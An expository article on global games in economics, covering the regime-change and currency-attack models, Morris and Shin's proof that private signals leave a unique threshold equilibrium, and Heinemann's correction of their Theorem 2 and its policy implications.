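# Threshold equilibria in global games: when private signals leave only one equilibrium

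## Why do coordination games have many equilibria, and what do private signals change?

In a coordination game, each player does best by acting as the others do. Depositors in a shaky bank, for example, can safely leave their money in if most others do, but may lose it if they wait while most others withdraw. Such games often have more than one Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no player would gain by being the only one to change. The theory then gives no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

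Economists developed global games partly to deal with this problem. In a global game, payoffs depend on a state of the world (the fundamental, written θ) that nobody observes. Each player sees a private signal of θ with a small random error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defined these games and showed that, with two players and two actions, a single outcome remains as the error shrinks toward zero. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied the idea to many speculators deciding whether to sell a currency, and showed that a little noise again left one equilibrium where there had been several.

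### The regime-change game

Later work mostly uses a simpler relative of the currency model. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) describes it as follows. There is a status quo, or regime, such as a currency peg, a bank or a dictatorship. A very large population of players (formally a continuum of total size 1, so that no single player can affect the result) simultaneously choose whether to attack the regime. The regime falls if the share who attack, A, is at least θ, so a higher θ means a stronger regime. Attacking has a cost c, between 0 and 1, and brings a reward of 1 if the regime falls.

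| | Regime falls (A ≥ θ) | Regime stands (A < θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 − c | −c |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

A player's decision depends only on the probability p they give to the collapse and the cost c of attacking. The expected payoff from attacking is p − c, so the player attacks if p is above c, refrains if p is below c, and is indifferent if they are equal. With a cost of 0.4, a player attacks only if they think collapse is at least 40% likely.

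But the probability of collapse depends on what everyone else does. When more players attack, each player's payoff from attacking rises or stays the same. Economists call this strategic complementarity. In the regime-change game, extra attackers don't change anyone's payoff until the share of players attacking reaches θ, at which point every attacker's payoff jumps by 1.

Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Angeletos (2004), in *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, divides the possible values of θ into three ranges.

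- If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls even when nobody attacks. Every player attacks, because attacking pays 1 − c whatever the others do.
- If θ is above 0 and no higher than 1, the regime is sound but vulnerable. When all the players expect a general attack, they all join it, the regime falls and each of them earns 1 − c. When they all expect calm, a lone attacker would lose c, so nobody attacks and the regime stands. Both outcomes are equilibria.
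- If θ is above 1, the regime survives an attack by the whole population, and every player refrains.

The ranges at the two ends are dominance regions, where one action is best whatever the others do. Between them, θ does not affect which equilibria exist. A regime that falls if 5% of the population attacks has the same two equilibria as one that falls only if 95% attack, and the cost of attacking makes no difference either, as long as it lies between 0 and 1. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, consider this a weakness of such models, since most people would expect a crisis to be more likely when the fundamentals are bad.

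### Currencies that were "ripe" for attack

Fixed exchange rates are the standard application. When traders sell a currency that the central bank has promised to hold at a given rate, the bank must either buy the currency, which uses up foreign reserves, or raise interest rates to make holding it attractive. Chamley (2012) compares speculators to hunters in a stag hunt, who catch the stag only if they hunt together. No speculator can force a devaluation alone, but speculators' combined funds are much larger than the central bank's reserves.

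The 1992 crisis in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) drew economists to the subject. The ERM kept member currencies within narrow bands against one another. *The Unstable EMS* (Eichengreen and Wyplosz, 1993) describes the crisis. After January 1987, the members went more than five years without a realignment. On 16 September 1992, the Bank of England reportedly spent as much as $20 billion, half its foreign exchange reserves, defending the pound. It raised its discount rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15. By the end of the day, the government had taken sterling out of the ERM, and Italy withdrew the lira later that night.

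The pound may have been bound to fall, or it may have fallen only because traders attacked it. In older models of currency crises, an attack only brings forward a collapse that bad policy has already made inevitable. In newer ones, which owe most to the economist Maurice Obstfeld, the peg could have lasted indefinitely, and policy changes only because of the attack. The mechanism varies among these newer models. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995) includes a case in which high unemployment makes a government unwilling to accept the economic harm of defending the peg.

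For the 1992 crisis, Eichengreen and Wyplosz point to the Maastricht treaty, which let a country join the monetary union only if it had kept its currency within its band for at least two years. A government forced out of the ERM might no longer qualify, so it lost its reason to continue austerity. Britain halved its discount rate as soon as it left, under the same government and Chancellor of the Exchequer. This is suggestive, but Eichengreen and Wyplosz do not treat it as decisive. They thought two models fitted the facts best, the self-fulfilling one and one in which traders correctly foresaw a policy change that was coming anyway.

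In their 1998 paper, Morris and Shin adopt Obstfeld's division of currencies into unstable, ripe for attack and stable. An unstable currency falls even if no speculator sells, and a ripe one falls if enough of them do. Speculators could also break the peg of a stable currency, but it would then drop by too little to cover their transaction costs. This is slightly different from what makes a regime safe in the regime-change game, but the difference matters little for the theory because in both versions not attacking is the best action whatever the others do.

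Morris and Shin write that, by most accounts, the ERM currencies had been ripe for attack for at least two years before the crisis, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before it fell. Concerted selling at any time in those periods would have forced a devaluation. A model with two equilibria can describe both the calm and the crisis, but it can't explain why the attacks came when they did, because nothing in it moves the players from one equilibrium to the other. Its users have to assume a shift in expectations that comes from outside the model.

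Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, doubted that the currencies had been vulnerable to attack for so long, arguing that a country should not be able to stay long in what others had called the crisis zone. If everyone knows that a peg must eventually fail, traders will want to sell just before the end. Foreseeing that, they will want to sell a little earlier, and so on back to the first date at which an attack can succeed. This reasoning is tight only if the peg is certain to fail, and Krugman makes a weaker case for pegs that merely might. Krugman also argued that anyone who thinks Britain's crisis was self-fulfilling must show that the attack of September 1992 could have succeeded several months earlier. Showing that the pound would have stayed in the ERM without the attack is not enough, because that is also true of an inevitable collapse. The claim about an earlier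 attack is hard to test because no such attack happened.

### Why a small error destroys common knowledge

Morris and Shin (2001) attribute the multiple equilibria to two assumptions that modellers had made for convenience: that the fundamentals are common knowledge, and that in equilibrium each player is certain what the others will do. Together, these assumptions let the players coordinate perfectly on either outcome. Neither assumption holds when players receive private signals.

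In the 1998 model, each speculator's signal x lies within ε of θ, and every value in that interval is equally likely. For Morris and Shin, the noise can represent errors in measuring the economy or small differences in how speculators interpret the same news.

A player's signal may be too high by as much as ε, so she can be sure that θ is above 0, and that the regime will not fall by itself, only if her signal is above ε. If her signal is ε too high and another player's is ε too low, the other signal is 2ε below hers. To be sure that everyone else is also sure, she therefore needs a signal above 3ε. To be sure that everyone is sure that everyone is sure, she needs one above 5ε. Each further level adds 2ε, so the nth level requires a signal above (2n − 1)ε.

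With an error of at most 0.01, a player whose signal is 0.5 can affirm the first 25 of these statements. The 25th requires a signal above 0.49 and the 26th a signal above 0.51. Cutting the maximum error to 0.001 raises the number to 250. Common knowledge requires infinitely many such statements, but a player with any given signal can affirm only finitely many, however small ε is. In the version with normally distributed errors, which Angeletos and colleagues use, the player can't affirm even the first statement, because an error of any size is possible and no signal rules out any value of θ.

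A doubt at the 26th remove can affect behaviour in a coordination game because a player's payoff depends on others, who act on their own beliefs. If her decision concerned only herself, she could ignore the states below 0 once she learned that θ was well above 0. But some of the other players have lower signals than hers and must consider players whose signals are lower still. This chain ends with players who would attack no matter what anyone else did. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, note that a complete treatment of beliefs about beliefs is likely to be intractable in general. Global games avoid this difficulty because a player's signal, a single number, determines her beliefs at every level.

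Morris and Shin suggest in their 1998 paper that investors' uncertainty about each other's beliefs may help explain why apparently minor news can set off a crisis. Many observers blamed the Mexican crisis of 1994 on rumours of political trouble in the province of Chiapas. On Morris and Shin's reading, such rumours could do damage even if no investor thought they carried real information about the economy, provided they left investors unsure what others believed. Morris and Shin offer this as an interpretation and do not test it.

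### What an equilibrium looks like with private signals

When players see different signals, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every signal a player might receive. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of rules, one for each player, in which each rule picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that player's signal and the other players' rules.

The natural strategy is to attack if the signal is at or below a cutoff x* and refrain if it is above, because a low signal is evidence of a weak regime. This is called a threshold (or switching) strategy. If a player's signal is so low that she gives θ ≤ 0 a probability above c, she should attack even if she expects no one to join her. If it is so high that she gives θ ≤ 1 a probability below c, she should refrain even if she expects everyone else to attack.

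Suppose that all the players use the same cutoff x*. The stronger the regime, the fewer of them receive signals below the cutoff, so the attack shrinks as θ rises. Meanwhile the attack needed to bring the regime down grows. The two therefore meet at a single state, the regime threshold θ*, and the regime falls if θ is at or below it. An equilibrium of this kind has to meet two conditions:

- Critical mass: when the state is exactly θ*, the share of players with signals at or below x* is just large enough to bring the regime down.
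- Indifference: a player whose signal is exactly x* thinks collapse has probability c, so that attacking and refraining are equally good for her.

Theorists call the player in the indifference condition the marginal player.

Suppose the cost is 0.4, the error is at most 0.1, and all values of θ over a wide range are equally likely before the signals arrive. A cutoff of 0.62 then satisfies both conditions. If θ is 0.6, signals are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, and 60% of them are at or below 0.62, which is exactly the share needed, so θ* is 0.6. The marginal player, whose signal is 0.62, thinks that θ lies between 0.52 and 0.72. She puts a 40% probability on θ being at or below 0.6, which equals the cost, so she is indifferent.

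A cutoff of 0.5 is not an equilibrium. It produces a regime threshold of 0.5, so the marginal player assigns a 50% probability to collapse. At a cost of 0.4, she strictly prefers to attack, and so do players with slightly higher signals, who are supposed to refrain under the cutoff rule.

In the equilibrium with the cutoff of 0.62, a regime of strength 0.3 always falls because every player's signal is at most 0.4, so they all attack. A regime of strength 0.8 always stands because every signal is at least 0.7, so nobody attacks. Under common knowledge, either regime could stand or fall.

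In the version with normal errors, y is the mean of the public information about θ, α is its precision (one divided by its variance) and β is the precision of the private signals. Angeletos and colleagues show that the two conditions then always have at least one solution. Whether they have only one depends on how β compares with α. If the private signals are too imprecise, several equilibria can exist, even though θ is still not common knowledge.

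## How did Morris and Shin prove that there is only one threshold?

In their 1998 paper, Morris and Shin leave out public information by assuming that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the signals arrive. They prove that the two equilibrium conditions then have exactly one solution, and that no other kind of equilibrium exists.

The proof depends mainly on the marginal player, whose signal equals the common cutoff. In equilibrium, this player's expected payoff from attacking must be zero. If that payoff always falls as the cutoff rises, it can be zero at only one cutoff.

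### The model

The government has pegged the exchange rate at e*. Without the peg, the rate would be f(θ), which rises with the strength of the economy, θ. A speculator attacks by selling one unit of the currency short, at a cost t. If the peg breaks, the attacker gains the fall in the rate, R(θ) = e* − f(θ), for a net payoff of R(θ) − t. If the peg holds, the attacker loses t. The reward R shrinks as θ rises, because the rate would fall less in a stronger economy. The regime-change game is the simpler case in which R is always 1 and t is the cost c.

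The government moves last, after seeing θ and the size of the attack. It abandons the peg if defending it costs at least as much as the peg is worth. Defence is more expensive when more speculators attack and cheaper when θ is higher. Each θ therefore has a critical mass a(θ), the smallest share of speculators whose attack breaks the peg. The critical mass is zero where the currency is unstable, and above that range it rises with θ.

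Because the errors are uniform and never exceed ε, a speculator with signal x thinks that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between x − ε and x + ε. This is not quite right near the ends of the line, since someone with a signal of 0 knows that θ can't be negative. Morris and Shin avoid the problem by assuming that 2ε is shorter than either the unstable range or the stable range. Speculators with these extreme signals then know what to do whatever the others are doing.

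Let π(x) be the share of speculators with signal x who attack. At this stage π can follow any pattern at all, including one in which speculators attack at some high signals and refrain at lower ones. In state θ, the size of the attack is the average of π(x) over the signals between θ − ε and θ + ε, and the peg breaks if this average is at least a(θ). The expected payoff from attacking with signal x is

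u(x, π) = (1/2ε) ∫ R(θ) dθ − t,

where the integral runs over those states between x − ε and x + ε in which the peg breaks. In equilibrium, a speculator attacks if u(x, π) is positive and refrains if it is zero or negative.

### More attackers make attacking more attractive

Lemma 1 compares two patterns of behaviour, the first with at least as many attackers as the second at every signal. The attack is then at least as large in every state under the first pattern, so the peg breaks wherever it breaks under the second, and perhaps in some other states too. Since R is never negative, these extra states cannot lower the payoff from attacking.

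Morris and Shin use this strategic complementarity to compare any pattern, however odd, with a simple threshold strategy.

### What happens to the marginal player as the cutoff rises

Let I_k be the threshold strategy with cutoff k. (It makes no difference what a player with signal exactly k does, because such players are a negligible part of the population.) The marginal player's payoff is then u(k, I_k). By Lemma 2, this payoff is continuous and strictly decreasing in k.

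The result is not obvious, because k appears twice in u(k, I_k), with opposing effects. Raising k raises the marginal player's own signal, so she expects a stronger currency, which makes attacking less attractive. It also makes the other players attack at higher signals, which by Lemma 1 makes attacking more attractive. The derivative test checks that the net effect always has the same sign.

Morris and Shin work out the net effect by finding the state at which the peg starts to hold. When everyone uses the cutoff k, the share who attack is 1 for states below k − ε and 0 for states above k + ε. In between it falls along a straight line, 1/2 − (θ − k)/(2ε). The critical mass a(θ) rises with θ, so the two are equal at a single state, the collapse state for that cutoff. Call this state k + ψ(k), so that ψ(k) is its distance from the cutoff, counted as negative if the collapse state is the lower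 of the two. Then

1/2 − ψ/(2ε) = a(k + ψ).

Differentiating both sides with respect to k gives −ψ′/(2ε) = a′(1 + ψ′), and solving for ψ′ gives

ψ′ = −a′ / (a′ + 1/(2ε)).

Since a′ is never negative and 1/(2ε) is positive, ψ′ is at most 0 and always above −1. When the cutoff rises by 0.1, the collapse state therefore rises too, but by no more than 0.1. It rises by no more than the cutoff because a stronger regime takes more attackers to bring down, and a larger share of the population has signals below the cutoff only when the state is lower relative to the cutoff.

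The marginal player's range of possible states, from k − ε to k + ε, rises by the full 0.1, but the peg breaks only in the lower part of that range, from k − ε to k + ψ(k). As k rises, this part gets shorter or stays the same length, and the rewards in it get smaller because all its states are stronger. The marginal player's payoff, u(k, I_k), therefore falls.

In Morris and Shin's model, the shrinking reward would be enough by itself to make the payoff fall, provided that ψ did not increase. In the regime-change game, the reward is constant, so the payoff falls only because the critical mass rises with θ.

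Galvão and Shalders (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication*, restate the proof and fill in some details. If k is so low that the marginal player knows the currency is unstable, the peg breaks in every state she considers possible. The formula for ψ′ does not apply there, but her payoff still falls as k rises because the rewards fall. They also show that, if all states are equally likely in advance, the argument works for non-uniform errors that never exceed ε, because more signals still fall below the cutoff only when the state is lower relative to it. The assumption that all states are equally likely matters more. With normal signals and public information, the effect of the others' higher cutoff can be larger, and the test can fail.

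### A worked example

Suppose the reward is 1, the cost is 0.4, the largest error is 0.05, and a(θ) = θ for states between 0 and 1. Let the states extend endlessly below 0 and above 1, which gives a dominance region at each end, and let every state be equally likely. A uniform distribution over an endless line is not a proper probability distribution, but the proof needs only the players' beliefs after they see their signals, and these are well defined.

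For a cutoff k between −0.05 and 1.05, the collapse state is (k + ε)/(1 + 2ε). The marginal player's payoff is

u(k, I_k) = 1 − t − (k + ε)/(1 + 2ε).

This is a straight line with a slope of −1/(1 + 2ε), or about −0.91.

| Common cutoff k | Collapse state | Distance ψ(k) | Marginal player's probability of collapse | Her payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.027 | 77% | 0.37 |
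| 0.40 | 0.409 | 0.009 | 59% | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.61 | 0.600 | −0.010 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.773 | −0.027 | 23% | −0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0.955 | −0.045 | 5% | −0.35 |

Only a cutoff of 0.61 makes the marginal player indifferent, and the regime threshold is then 0.6. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives the general solution for this kind of game, which in the notation used here is x* = (1 + 2ε)(1 − c) − ε and θ* = 1 − c. With an error of up to 0.1 instead of 0.05, the cutoff would be 0.62, as in the earlier example, and the threshold would still be 0.6.

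The slope of −0.91 is a small difference between two large effects. If the marginal player's signal rose by 0.01 while the others kept their cutoff, the probability she assigns to collapse would fall by 10 percentage points. If the others raised their cutoff by 0.01 while her signal stayed the same, that probability would rise by about 9.1 points. When both happen, it falls by 0.9 points.

### Ruling out every other equilibrium

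Lemma 2 shows that u(k, I_k) can be zero at no more than one cutoff. Morris and Shin use the dominance regions to show that it does reach zero. If k is very low, the marginal player knows that the currency is unstable, so her payoff is positive. If k is very high, she knows that it is stable, so her payoff is negative. The payoff is continuous, so it must be zero at some cutoff in between, which is x*.

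So far this leaves open the possibility of equilibria that are not threshold strategies. Lemma 3 excludes them by bracketing. Take any equilibrium pattern π and mark two signals:

- x_low is the lowest signal at which some speculators start to refrain. Below it, everyone attacks.
- x_high is the highest signal at which some speculators still attack. Above it, nobody does.

x_low can't be above x_high, because at any signal between them everyone would be attacking and nobody would be.

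Some speculators with signals at or just above x_low refrain from attacking, so the payoff from attacking at x_low can't be positive. Under the threshold strategy with cutoff x_low, everyone attacks below x_low, as they do under π, but nobody attacks above it, while under π some speculators may. The threshold strategy therefore has no more attackers than π at any signal, and by Lemma 1 the payoff from attacking is no higher. So u(k, I_k) is zero or negative at k = x_low. By Lemma 2 that happens only at x* and above, so x_low is at least x*.

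The same reasoning applied to x_high shows that it is at most x*. Since x_low is at least x* and no higher than x_high, both must equal x*. In every equilibrium, speculators therefore attack when their signals are below x* and refrain when their signals are above it.

Suppose, in the worked example, that everyone attacked with signals below 0.3, refrained between 0.3 and 0.5, attacked again between 0.5 and 0.7, and refrained above 0.7. Even if everyone with a signal below 0.7 attacked, a speculator with a signal of 0.7 would get at most about −0.08 from attacking. She would therefore refrain, and so would speculators with slightly lower signals, contrary to the pattern. At a signal of 0.3, attacking would pay at least 0.28 even if nobody with a higher signal attacked. Speculators with signals just above 0.3 would therefore attack, which also contradicts the pattern.

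These lemmas show that only the x* strategy can be an equilibrium. It is one if, when everyone else follows it, players with signals below x* want to attack and players with signals above x* want to refrain. Galvão and Shalders prove this by showing that, with the others' cutoff held fixed, the payoff from attacking falls as a player's own signal rises. It falls because a higher signal shifts the range of states she considers possible towards those in which the peg holds or the reward is smaller.

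Lemma 3 assumes that the players are in equilibrium, so each correctly anticipates the others' strategies. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, reach the same cutoff without that assumption by iteratively deleting dominated strategies.

### From the cutoff to the regime threshold

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, is that there is a single state θ* such that, in any equilibrium, the government abandons the peg if θ is at or below θ* and keeps it otherwise. This follows from Lemma 3 because, once everyone uses the cutoff x*, the attack curve falls and the critical mass rises as θ increases, so they cross only once.

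In the worked example, everyone attacks when θ is below 0.56 and nobody does when it is above 0.66. At θ = 0.59, 70% of the players attack and only 59% are needed, so the regime falls. At θ = 0.61, 50% attack and 61% are needed, so the regime survives. The share attacking equals the share needed at θ = 0.6.

Between 0.56 and 0.60 the attack succeeds but some players stay out of it, and between 0.60 and 0.66 the attack fails and the players who joined it lose their 0.4. Neither could happen in the common-knowledge equilibria, where everyone does the same thing and correctly expects the result. Here the players all follow the same strategy, but their signals differ, so near the threshold some attack and others refrain.

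### The error in Theorem 2

Having shown that θ* is unique, Morris and Shin tried to find where it lies when the signals become almost exact. In their Theorem 2, they concluded that θ* approaches the solution of R(θ*) = 2t as ε goes to zero. They reasoned that a speculator with a signal of θ* thinks the peg is as likely to break as to hold. She would then have an even chance of receiving R(θ*) and pay t for certain, so she would be indifferent if half the reward equals the cost.

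Heinemann (2000), in a three-page comment on the paper, showed that this is wrong except in a special case. The correct condition is

(1 − a(θ*)) R(θ*) = t.

The two conditions agree only if the critical mass at the threshold happens to be one half.

The marginal player's expected reward is an integral divided by 2ε, and both go to zero as ε does. Morris and Shin therefore used L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the numerator and denominator with their derivatives. But when they differentiated the integral, they mistakenly treated x* and θ* as fixed, though both depend on ε.

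The marginal player's signal, x*, generally differs from θ*. The gap between them matters even as it shrinks with ε, because her range of possible states shrinks just as fast. In the worked example, the gap is 0.01 when ε is 0.05, and 0.001 when ε is 0.005. In both cases the regime falls in the lowest 40% of the range, so she assigns collapse a probability of 40%, rather than the 50% she would assign if x* equalled θ*.

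That probability is always 1 − a(θ*) in this model, whatever the size of the error. The marginal player knows her signal but not how it ranks among the others. If θ is at the bottom of her range, nearly everyone else has a lower signal than hers, and if θ is at the top, nearly everyone has a higher one. Since all the states in between are equally likely, she thinks the share of others with a higher signal is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, which is called the uniform rank belief. The players with lower signals attack, so she thinks the size of the attack is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a(θ*) is 0.6, for example, the chance that the attack reaches it is 0.4.

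Heinemann proves the corrected condition by bounding the cost t from below and above. The peg breaks in the states from x* − ε up to θ*, which make up a fraction 1 − a(θ*) of the marginal player's range. The reward falls from R(x* − ε) to R(θ*) across these states, so her expected reward, which must equal t, lies between (1 − a(θ*))R(θ*) and (1 − a(θ*))R(x* − ε). As ε goes to zero, x* − ε and θ* converge, and so do the two bounds.

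To see how much the correction can matter, suppose that R(θ) = 1 − θ, a(θ) = θ and t = 0.16. The original formula requires 1 − θ* = 0.32, so θ* = 0.68. Heinemann's requires (1 − θ*)² = 0.16, so θ* = 0.60. This example can also be solved without taking a limit. The exact condition is (1 − θ*)²(1 + ε) = 0.16, so the threshold is about 0.610 when ε is 0.05 and 0.602 when ε is 0.01, and it approaches 0.60 as ε goes to zero.

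The error in Theorem 2 does not affect uniqueness. Theorem 1 and the three lemmas hold for any ε that satisfies the model's assumptions, and none of them uses Theorem 2. Heinemann takes the unique threshold as established and corrects only its location. In their later survey of global games, Morris and Shin write that Theorem 2 "gave an incorrect statement of this condition" and thank Heinemann for pointing out the error. They derive the corrected condition from the uniform rank belief and show that it holds in the limit for many other distributions of the state and the signal errors.

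### What the correction changed for policy

The original formula does not contain the critical mass a(θ), the share of speculators' total funds needed to break the peg. This share falls when speculators have more money and rises under capital controls. If a(θ) has no effect on the threshold when ε is close to zero, then neither the amount of "hot money" nor controls on it should matter much when speculators have precise information. Morris and Shin therefore concluded that capital controls work best when observers disagree widely about the state of the economy.

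The corrected formula reverses the conclusion. Heinemann points out that a higher critical mass lowers the threshold even when the signals are almost exact, so capital controls work even if everyone can see the fundamentals fairly clearly. Suppose controls in the last example cut speculators' funds by a fifth, which raises the critical mass from θ to 1.25θ. The threshold then falls from 0.60 to about 0.53. Under the original formula, it would have stayed at 0.68.

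Morris and Shin's survey applies the same reasoning to a central bank that builds up reserves or arranges a line of credit. Either step raises the critical mass, which makes a collapse less likely. In the small-noise limit, this happens only because speculators become less willing to attack, not because the extra reserves defeat attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The correction also changed the analysis of taxes on currency trading. In both versions, a higher cost of attacking, t, lowers the threshold θ*. In the 1998 paper, each unit of extra cost lowers θ* by 2/f′, so a tax would do least where f is steep, which Morris and Shin associated with speculative attacks that have drastic effects. In Heinemann's version, the effect also depends on how quickly the critical mass rises with θ, and the slope of the reward has a weight of only 1 − a(θ*), which equals t/R(θ*). If the cost of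 attacking is small compared with the reward, this slope has little influence. A small tax can then have a large effect even against a severe crisis, as long as the critical mass does not change much with θ.

Heinemann and Illing also dispute advice in the 1998 paper that does not depend on Theorem 2. Morris and Shin had suggested that governments could calm markets with prominent public announcements, which would restore common knowledge that the fundamentals were sound. They argued that the $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size. Heinemann and Illing reply that restoring common knowledge of θ also restores both equilibria. In the worked example with a constant reward, a regime of strength 0.7 is safe if players have only their private signals, but if the government announces that θ is 0.7, an attack by everyone becomes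 an equilibrium again. Announcing that θ is 0.3 makes survival possible for a regime that would otherwise certainly fall.

Heinemann and Illing prefer to make private information more precise without making it common knowledge, for example by answering individual requests for data. In the model with uniform errors and a reward that falls with θ, this lowers the threshold, as in the fall from 0.610 to 0.602 above. Larger errors encourage attacks because they widen, in both directions, the range of states the marginal player considers possible. The weak states added at the lower end bring large rewards, while in the states added at the upper end she loses only the same t as before. If the reward is constant, the weaker states bring no larger reward, so the precision of the signals has no effect on θ*. Heinemann and Illing also warn that the result depends on the uniform distributions, and that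 with normal ones more precise signals do not always make attacks less likely.

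## Why does the argument exclude every other strategy, and not only other thresholds?

The claim that a global game has a unique outcome can mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

- Only one threshold strategy is an equilibrium.
- No other equilibrium of any kind exists, not even one in which players attack at low signals, refrain at higher ones and attack again at still higher ones.
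- Only one strategy survives the iterated deletion of dominated strategies, in which players repeatedly discard any strategy that cannot be a best reply to those that remain.

The derivative test shows only that there is a single threshold equilibrium. Morris and Shin (1998) needed a further lemma to exclude all other equilibria. The claim about deletion is stronger because it does not assume that the players are in equilibrium. A player who doubts that the others will play their equilibrium strategies may have good reason not to play hers. Deletion assumes only that the players are rational, that they are all sure of this, that they are all sure the others are sure of it, and so on.

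In many games with a single equilibrium, more than one strategy survives the iterated deletion of dominated strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, in which each player chooses each move with equal probability, but deletion removes nothing because every move is the best reply to some move of the opponent. Global games differ because of strategic complementarity.

### An investment game with two players

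The simplest example is a game that Morris and Shin take from van Damme and Carlsson for their survey. Two players each decide whether to invest in a project. Here θ is the return on the project, not the strength of a regime, so high signals favour investing, whereas low signals favour attacking in the regime-change game.

| Payoff to a player who | Other player invests | Other player stays out |
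|---|---|---|
| Invests | θ | θ − 1 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |

If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which neither player randomizes: both invest, or both stay out.

Now suppose that each player sees only a private signal of θ with a normal error of standard deviation σ, and that all values of θ are equally likely in advance. A player with signal x expects θ to be x on average. The other player's signal differs from hers by two independent errors, so she thinks it is normally distributed around x with standard deviation √2σ. If the other player invests only at signals above k, he stays out with probability Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Her expected payoff from investing is then

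x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

This payoff rises with her own signal x and falls as the other player's cutoff k rises. Her best reply is therefore also a threshold strategy. She should invest if her signal is above b(k), the value of x at which the payoff is zero. This value solves x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)), and it is higher when the other player is more cautious.

A player can first delete staying out at any signal above 1, because investing then has a positive expected payoff even if the other player is certain to stay out. She can also delete investing at any signal below 0, because investing then has a negative expected payoff even if the other player is certain to invest. She cannot yet delete either action at signals between 0 and 1.

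In the second round, each player knows that the other invests at signals above 1 and stays out at signals below 0. Of the strategies left, the one that invests least does so only above 1. If σ is 0.5, the best reply is to invest above b(1), about 0.676. Any other surviving strategy makes investing at least as attractive, so a player with a signal above 0.676 invests whichever of these strategies she expects the other player to use. The strategy that invests most does so at every signal above 0. The best reply to that is to invest above b(0), about 0.324, so a player with a signal below 0.324 stays out. Later rounds repeat the calculation with the new cutoffs.

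| Round | Players must invest above | Players must stay out below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.676 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.437 |
| 4 | 0.523 | 0.477 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The process can converge only to a cutoff that is the best reply to itself. Setting x = k gives k = Φ(0) = 0.5, so both columns approach 0.5. The only strategy that survives is to invest when the signal is above 0.5 and stay out when it is below.

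At every step of this argument, the other player may use any strategy that is still available, however irregular, whether or not it is a threshold strategy. The most cautious and the boldest of the available strategies are always threshold strategies, and all the others lie between them.

Theorists often call this process contagion, because behaviour in the dominance regions spreads to signals far from them. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe the "remote influence" of these regions. If σ is 0.01, a player with a signal of 0.6 is practically certain that θ is far from 1, but a chain of players with neighbouring signals links her choice to the dominance regions.

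Not every kind of uncertainty has this effect. In the stag hunt, a hunter can go after hares alone or join a hunt for a stag, which succeeds only if everyone takes part. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 1 and staying out of the hunt is worth 0.8. Each of three hunters has an independent 5% chance of coming across a hare worth more than his share of the stag. A hunter who has seen no hare then thinks there is a 90% chance that neither of the others has seen one. He should hunt the stag if he expects them to do so in that case, and stay out if he expects them not to, so both outcomes remain equilibria. Whether a hunter has seen a hare gives him no information about what the others have seen, so there is no chain of neighbouring signals along which doubt could spread. A global game has such a chain because all the signals are estimates of the same θ.

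### Why nothing survives between the largest and smallest strategies

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove a general theorem that covers such cases. In a game with strategic complementarities, the strategies that survive deletion have a largest and a smallest member, and both are equilibria.

In the regime-change game, one strategy is larger than another if it involves attacking at all the same signals and at some others too. The largest strategy is to attack at every signal. A player has the most reason to attack when everyone else uses this strategy, so if she would still refrain at some signal, she can rule out attacking there. Her best reply to the largest strategy is therefore the largest strategy left after the first round of elimination, the best reply to that one is the largest left after the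 second round, and so on.

These strategies can only shrink from round to round, so they approach a limit. The limit must be a best reply to itself, and therefore an equilibrium, since otherwise another round would remove more. The same process rises from the strategy of never attacking to the smallest surviving strategy, which is also an equilibrium.

Both of these equilibria are threshold strategies. If everyone else always attacks, a player attacks only up to some signal, because a higher signal makes collapse less likely. Her best reply to a threshold strategy is also a threshold strategy, so both sequences consist of threshold strategies, and their limits are threshold strategies too. If the derivative test shows only one threshold equilibrium, the two limits must be the same. All surviving strategies lie between them, so only one can survive.

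Milgrom and Roberts add that in a symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, the largest and smallest equilibria are symmetric too. Showing that there is only one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same cutoff therefore also rules out equilibria in which players use different cutoffs.

Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, review two further results that connect the theorem to games with private signals. In 1990, Vives showed that a game with strategic complementarities at every value of the state still has them when players receive private signals. Van Zandt and Vives later gave conditions under which the largest and smallest equilibria are monotone, which means that with two actions they consist of threshold strategies. The main conditions are that a higher state always favours the same action, and that a higher signal shifts a player's beliefs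 towards higher states and higher signals for the other players.

The regime-change game has a continuum of players, which raises technical problems for theories of what players believe about one another. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, extend the result to such populations, showing that there is a unique equilibrium if and only if each player has a unique surviving action for each belief she might hold. Their theorem assumes continuous payoffs, but payoffs in the regime-change game jump when the attack reaches the critical size, so this game needs a direct proof, like the one in Morris and Shin's survey.

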